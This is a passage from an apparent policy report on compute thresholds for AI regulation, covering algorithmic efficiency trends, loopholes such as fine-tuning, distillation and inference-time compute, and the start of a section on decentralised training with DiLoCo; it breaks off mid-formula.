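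Developers can save compute by changing the model's design, its training data or its training recipe. A mixture-of-experts design, for example, uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Developers can improve the data by adding more text or filtering it more carefully. The recipe covers how the software adjusts the parameters and how the developer divides a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, so developers who had followed the earlier advice could train a better model with the same compute.

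Researchers measure a saving in compute by comparing how much the old and new methods need to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one takes 4 × 10^18, the saving is 2×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small Transformers, changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than 2×. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total of 21.7×, but the changes together saved only 7.9×. Multiplying the savings reported in research papers would therefore exaggerate progress.

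Better data may reduce the compute needed for training more than better model design does, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were scraping the whole internet and training classifiers to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

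The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than any of the usual estimates. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They also say that the main contribution of better designs was to make very large runs possible.

Some improvements speed up training without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, does the same mathematics but spends less time waiting for memory. A smaller cluster can then finish the run in the same time, which weakens monitoring more than the FLOP threshold.

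### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose a capability takes C0 operations to reach today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the requirement falls tenfold after t years, where g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g. With g = 3, that is 2.1 years.

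| Yearly fall in compute needed | Requirement after one year (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months | 13 months |

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, but the rates at the bottom of the table can't last long. Sixtyfold progress each year for three years would reduce a training run of 10^26 operations to about 5 × 10^20, which one H100 running at 25 percent of peak could finish in about three weeks. A single chip is very unlikely to train the equivalent of a current frontier model in 2029, so if the sixtyfold estimate is right at all, it applies only to a short period.

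Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this cuts the price of a given capability almost fourfold annually. Denain and Wu's range for the cost of 10^26 FLOP is $120 million to $560 million. A capability that costs that much today would cost $8 million to $37 million two years later.

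### Threefold a year, from history

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, though most people quote threefold.

This estimate covers only pretraining, and it stops in 2023. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan points out has no effect on pretraining loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Some of that growth came from using more compute, but an estimate that ends in 2023 misses whatever part came from better methods.

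The estimate of the historical rate may also be too high. Models with better methods also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would leave a gain of roughly twofold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues object that the size of an efficiency gain depends on the size of the model. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at several scales. At an easy level of performance, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. At a harder level, which both designs needed more compute to reach, it was 29 times more efficient. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

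Researchers could account for 3,360× of the 22,000× gain in training efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the explained gain came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. So part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may be a few that became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

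This is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. But if they are right, a company with a small cluster has gained much less from the past decade of research than the historical rate suggests. The compute needed for a fixed capability should also fall more slowly over time, because each reduction moves training to a smaller scale, where the best methods help less. The slow rate that Patel and Han's small models imply is consistent with this.

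Companies' own figures probably have the same bias. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how companies calculate these figures and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, and reports an efficiency gain of about 3×. Testing the new methods at the 2025 scale might have shown a gain of only 2.5×.

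A regulator needs to know how much compute the 2026 methods would take to match the 2025 model. With a gain of 2.5×, they would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or somewhat more if the gain shrinks at that smaller scale. Companies could work this out from their own experiments, and a regulator could ask for the result at its own threshold instead of one overall rate.

### Sixfold a year, from test scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced the sixfold estimate from test results. Individual tests are a poor way to measure progress over several years, because weak models score nothing on hard tests and strong models get nearly everything right on easy ones. Ho and colleagues put models and tests on a single scale:

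expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and the slope describes how widely the difficulty of the questions varies within a test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The equation was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The estimated capability was 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Comparing these values with estimates of training compute shows how much less compute newer models need for the same capability.

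The method can compare models that never took the same test, and it doesn't assume that capability depends on compute or rises over time. But one number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than the equation predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that includes images. A law about help with pathogens depends on one particular skill, and the compute needed for that skill could fall faster or slower than the average.

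Outsiders' compute figures are another weakness in these estimates, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. If the figures overestimated the compute used to train recent models by more than they did for older ones, training efficiency improved faster than the estimates suggest.

### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold, for catching up

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, one of the people who proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) measures how quickly anyone matches an existing capability with less compute. Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the strongest models. Catching up may be easier, because other developers know the capability is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

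Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability was falling, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common tests. For each level on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year. An average with weights chosen by judgement gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

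The estimates vary widely between levels. At one level, the requirement fell 2-fold a year, based on two models. At another, it fell almost 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. A critic in the comments argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, the critic said, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and a median of still 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim but noted that removing just two models had changed the average considerably.

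Other objections remain. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, or the test questions may leak into the training data. Reasoning models use more of their compute after training, so training compute understates the total compute needed for a good answer. Scher also had to leave out closed models with unreliable compute estimates. OpenAI's o1, for instance, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the later fall in required compute less steep.

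Their forecasts ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that threefold was too low a figure for catching up and, taking Scher's data at face value, forecast that the compute needed to match one efficient DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. After allowing for other evidence, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

To keep catching a fixed capability, a threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. Assuming that this compute falls sixfold to twentyfold a year would fit most of the recent evidence, and the threshold would then have to fall tenfold about every 9 to 15 months. The actual rate could be much faster or slower, and progress may not be smooth. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's figures for 13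 of its models and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

Efficiency may not have improved seven times faster, because larger runs also reduce the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. Outsiders don't know how much compute each model used, so they can't tell how much the research and the larger runs each contributed. If gw is right, a regulator could see almost no change for two years and then have a threshold go out of date in six months.

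### More developers, and stronger leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more developers afford any given capability (the "access effect") and lets every developer, including the biggest spenders, get more out of the same budget (the "performance effect"). As a result, old capabilities spread while the biggest spenders are still the first to reach new ones.

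Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a company that still trains with 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 9 × 10^25. A leader that started at 10^26 FLOP and increased its compute fivefold a year, the recent trend for the largest models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would be using 2.5 × 10^27. With the better methods, that is equivalent to 2.25 × 10^28 FLOP with the original ones. The smaller company has nearly reached the leader's starting point, but the leader now has 250 times as much compute as the smaller company, up from 10 times.

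Because of the access effect, a fixed threshold misses more capabilities over time. A capability that only covered developers could reach in one year later becomes available to developers the law doesn't cover. The problem is worst for a ban. If research kept making training three times more efficient each year under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, developers could legally train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP models after about four years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half.

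Leading developers stay above the threshold if they keep increasing the size of their training runs, but the performance effect makes their models more capable. Duties that seemed proportionate for the first models above 10^26 operations may therefore be too light for later ones. A threshold can still reveal new dangers early, because the developers using the most compute encounter them first. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want those developers to test for emerging risks and share what they find, and governments to prepare for the same capabilities becoming widely available.

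This argument holds only if the leaders are above the threshold, but Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency also differs between companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their figures. If he is right, a single threshold is more lenient towards the companies with the most efficient methods.

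### Whether research needs the chips too

Researchers have to run experiments to find better methods, so a limit on hardware might also slow the fall in compute requirements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treating algorithmic progress as a result of spending on compute. They apply the model to the length of task that AI agents can complete, which grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, as did compute. In their model, slower growth in compute means proportionally slower growth in task length. But they assume the link between compute and algorithmic progress, so their results can't show that it exists.

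*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them all in about two days.

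Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

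However, compute requirements are growing. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will be 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might have some effect, though it would be very strict by the standards of the leading companies.

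The study counts only experiments that appeared in the paper introducing each method. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, innovations that companies kept secret, and everything after pretraining. These omissions understate how much compute the research used. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the minimum compute needed may be lower than Barnett's figures.

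Being unable to run larger tests seems the most serious limitation, given what Gundlach and colleagues found. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but most of its advantage appears only in much larger runs, and somebody has to do those runs to find out which small improvements still help at that scale. Strict hardware limits would probably still let researchers come up with ideas, but would make the good ones harder to identify and less valuable.

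Recent experience doesn't settle how much this matters. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of compute holding it back. This is evidence against the view that research can hardly speed up without more chips, but Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. These companies also have far more compute than anyone under a cap would, so their experience is weak evidence about research under one.

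### What a regulator can do

The simplest response is to lower the compute threshold, as Anthropic recommends for large developers. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for about 15 months of progress, and then the state would need to lower it again. Each reduction covers more developers whose models are harmless. Applying the lower threshold only to large companies would avoid most of this problem, but it would do nothing about small companies gaining access to old capabilities.

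Lowering a ban's compute threshold requires monitoring smaller clusters. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 90 days on 500 H100s, while a run of 10^23 FLOP takes the same time on only 50, which fit in a handful of servers. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible eventually if progress doesn't slow, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

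A government could instead keep the threshold at the level of the newest models and accept that older capabilities will spread. It would use the time before a new capability spreads to prepare, for instance by fixing software that a new model has learned to attack. This burdens developers the least, but it gives no protection against a harm that has no good defence, and the time may be short. Defenders have about two years before the compute requirement falls tenfold if it falls threefold a year, and seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year. backslashN describes a proposal known as Plan A that also depended on time. It would have allowed developers to publish their methods, on the theory that every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored. backslashN raises the concern that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough.

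The remaining option is to restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need to do this to restrain AI for more than a few months, ideally by targeting only research that makes AI more capable in general. Officials could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might have trouble hiding it.

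This option has much more serious drawbacks than the other two. Governments would be policing ideas, and they would lose useful research along with the dangerous kind. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. A limit on companies' research compute, such as the one Westover and Sheffield try to define, would be less intrusive, but Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that it would have to be very tight to stop most of them. Barnett also warns that tracking people would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, so this option may be available only for a short time. Acting too late would be hard to correct, because Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

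## Models built from other models or improved in use

Better methods help a developer that trains a model from scratch, but a developer can often reduce the training compute it needs far more by starting from a model that someone else has trained, or by letting a modest model compute for longer before it answers. The result may be much more capable than the developer's own training compute suggests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines these shortcuts and proposes a rule for counting compute in each case. Its US recommendations address President Biden's executive order, whose threshold the state laws have kept.

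| Shortcut | Estimated saving in training compute | Recommended counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | No estimate | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Training a new model with an existing one as teacher | Up to about 10× | Cover every model whose teacher is above the threshold, or cut the threshold tenfold |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20–76% | Cut the threshold by half, or by four fifths to be cautious |
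| Spending more compute on each answer | About 100×, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it |

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a particular skill or manner. Anyone who has the parameters can do it, so open-weight models are the natural starting point, and some are now very strong. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third on a leading independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Just holding this model in memory at one byte per parameter takes about 35 H100s, which a small company can rent but a hobbyist probably won't.

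Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pretraining. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the point at which fine-tuning amounts to retraining. They took a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that is clearly not noise. If loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute, a fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute. That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

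This calculation describes general improvement from more pretraining, but carefully chosen data can improve a model more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance using 0.1 to 1 percent of its pretraining compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill therefore can't rely much on the 15 percent threshold. The rule also produces an odd result when a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but the fine-tuning doesn't count because it is only 13 percent of the original compute.

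California's SB 53 has no such minimum. But its definition of a frontier developer counts only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that adds a little training to someone else's very large model seems to fall outside it, even if the resulting model is highly capable.

### Europe's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant difference is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the company must notify the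 Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The basic documentation only has to cover the modification.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how high this threshold is. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, and a third of that is 1.27 × 10^25. Suppose a company trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of medical text. That takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or 0.06 percent of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. To cross the line with ordinary training, it would need about 5.2 trillion tokens and, at Denain and Wu's prices, between $15 million and $71 million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

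A modifier often can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. In that case, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 405B, this substitute would be about a quarter of the cutoff based on the model's actual compute, so a company planning a big modification has a reason to look up the original's compute.

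The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the addition is only 28 percent of the original compute. The second company therefore isn't the modified model's provider under the one-third test, and the original developer's version never reached the threshold. This can happen with any starting model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because adding a third to that figure gives exactly 10^25. A chain of companies could go further, each adding 30 percent of the original compute without becoming a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid that problem by adding up successive rounds of fine-tuning.

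The Commission could still designate such a model. The one-third figure is only an indication of what counts as a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the figure and adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Enlarging a model

A developer can also build a larger model from a small trained one. The developer copies the small model's parameters into the larger network, adds new ones, either derived from the old ones or set separately, and trains the result. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random numbers, because part of it is already trained.

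The range of 20 to 76 percent comes from several experiments with small models. One method saved 44.7 percent of the compute for BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, but only 22.5 percent for GPT2-Medium. Another saved 39.2 percent on BERT-Base, 59.9 percent on a small GPT model and 76.4 percent on DeiT-B, which is an image classifier rather than a language model. These savings may not carry over to a run a million times larger.

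Suppose that training a model from scratch would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and that enlarging a smaller model instead would save half of that. The developer would then need 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the American threshold with an equally capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. Their figures for Europe are a tenth as high.

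The Commission's guidelines require a provider that starts from existing parameters to include the compute used to train them, so a company can't restart the count by adding new parameters. SB 53 probably has the same effect for a developer enlarging its own model. Neither adjusts the threshold for the compute that enlargement saves. That seems reasonable, because enlargement is one of many efficient training methods, and setting a separate threshold for each would be impractical.

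### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains a "student" model on the results. The developer needs only an account with access to the teacher, not its parameters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

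If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three millionths of the compute Alibaba used to train the model. That is about 26 H100-hours and would cost less than $100. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Companies do this on a much larger scale. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax and over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 26 billion tokens and cost about $260,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

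European rules count very little of the compute behind those tokens. The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the total, but a teacher that uses a trillion parameters per token needs only 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 26 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the European threshold. A distiller would also struggle to calculate this figure accurately, since it doesn't know the teacher's size. The Commission explicitly leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, which might be 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 doesn't count the compute used to generate the data or to train the teacher.

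Still, the Commission had a good reason to leave out the teacher's training. If that compute counted in full, the Shanghai researchers' model could have exceeded a threshold meant for the largest developers, even though they spent only $100 training it. The recommendation to cover every model whose teacher is above the threshold has the same problem.

The evidence for the alternative, a threshold ten times lower for student models, is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos reason that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher and therefore needs about ten times less compute for comparable abilities. But students usually lose some of the teacher's abilities, and in their direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The evidence from reinforcement learning is stronger. In one experiment, an agent that learned from already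 trained agents matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below. SB 53 would still cover the developer, though most of the law's duties would concern the unreleased model. In Europe, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product, which might include training the student. A regulator would have to know that the teacher existed, and the lack of independent checks that Ansari found extends to distillation and fine-tuning.

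### The accusation of September 2026

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly bought access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

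The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they complain that these companies broke the terms of use and took capabilities that the American developers had restricted. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They describe DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. A FLOP count for the same model would similarly leave out the compute used to produce that data.

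Some of the advisory's dates are wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the distillation dates would still be too early for the two distilled models.

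China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had made a similar defence in talks with American officials in July, and had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. The ministry is right that the technique is standard, but this point doesn't answer the complaint about how the companies obtained access.

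### How much distillation explains

One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also calls distillation essential to their rise, and says step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable capability to copy because it is the most expensive to build. Just Security quoted a weaker claim from Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, that distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

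*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) strongly disputes that Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. Beren accepts that data from frontier models gives a student model a very good start on reasoning, but considers distillation far from the main driver of progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers also told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's models to have a negligible effect on its next model, but described much broader use by Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

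The available figures don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That lag could reflect copying the leaders, but it could also reflect independent research with fewer chips. Chinese companies do have far fewer chips: according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. Distillation is an obvious candidate for what makes up part of that difference, but the number of tokens a company took is poor evidence of how much they helped. A better test would be how these companies' models change once American developers cut off their access.

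A compute threshold can cover the developers of distilled models only if those models still need large training runs of their own. So far, the strongest ones seem to. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and Moonshot AI still had to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A fairly low threshold can cover companies like Moonshot, but not a small team that uses a stronger model's answers to teach an open-weight model one skill.

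The teacher's owner is better placed than a regulator to stop that, because it can see the requests. The three American agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has argued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that models built this way may not hold up over time as such defences improve.

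The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor requests to it when someone else runs it to teach another model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that lawfully learned from Moonshot AI's Kimi when building its own model, Inkling. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities could have passed to Inkling through a model that Anthropic doesn't control.

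### More compute for each answer

A developer can have a model do more work when someone uses it, without changing the model or adding to its training compute. The model can reason at greater length, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. It can also work as an agent, using tools and checking its results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) illustrates the problem with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if extra compute at inference makes up the difference.

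Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than normal can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. The gains usually level off after that. They continue in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This is probably because a program can check which of many attempts is correct.

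Heavy inference takes a lot of compute for a popular service. As a rule of thumb, an efficiently trained 10^24 FLOP model needs about 10^11 operations per token, and a 10^26 FLOP model needs about 10^12. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the larger model uses about 10^15 operations. The smaller one normally uses about 10^14, but at 1,000 times normal inference it uses about 10^17. Each answer from the smaller model then takes about 10^17 more operations than one from the larger model. Training the smaller model saved about 10^26 operations, so it uses less compute overall only for roughly the first billion answers.

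Mass-market companies will quickly generate more than a billion answers, so they have good reason to train the larger model. Someone planning an attack might need only 10,000. At 10^17 operations per answer, that is 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,100 H100-hours at 25 percent of peak speed, and costs a few thousand dollars. If the exchange rate holds for the skill in question, cost deters commercial evasion of a training threshold much more than it deters misuse.

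Adding inference to the count, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, would be difficult. Whoever runs the model decides how much inference to use, often long after training, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether its model would cross the threshold. Their conversion rates also differ between tasks. None of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed, in the AI Act, Biden's executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code, imposes any duty based on inference.

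Inference at scale does need enough hardware to be noticed. A billion of those heavy answers a month would take about 10^26 operations, enough to keep roughly 156,000 H100s busy. Ansari points out that the cloud companies that rent out training clusters also serve inference, so the same identity checks and record-keeping could in principle apply. In practice, though, a training customer books a large cluster for months, while inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often from other software. Checking each request would also intrude on users' privacy far more than checking a training run.

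Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis in use. The rating means only that the underlying technology exists, and it applies when users have low to medium skill and the company running the model cooperates. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model. The ratings also cover only large commercial providers, and someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own chips sends no requests to a provider.

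## Training spread across many sites

A developer can spread a training run across several sites. This takes at least as much compute as training at one site, so it doesn't help the developer stay below a compute threshold. But it can make the run harder to find, because much of the monitoring described earlier relies on detecting a large cluster.

Slow connections used to rule out training large models across many sites. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that cut the data sites need to exchange by a factor of hundreds, and groups of strangers have used such methods to train language models over the internet.

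### Why the chips normally sit together

In ordinary pretraining, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model must combine their adjustments into one update after every batch before starting the next. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the delay this would cause on a slow network with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that needed about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

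Faster cables solve only part of the problem, because light in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres and every switch adds a delay. A single broken or slow chip can also delay all the others. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one building with very fast links, which creates a large site that uses a lot of power and that a regulator can find.

### How DiLoCo works

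DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site work alone for long stretches. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout training:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends off the difference.
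4. A coordinator averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version to every site.

For M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

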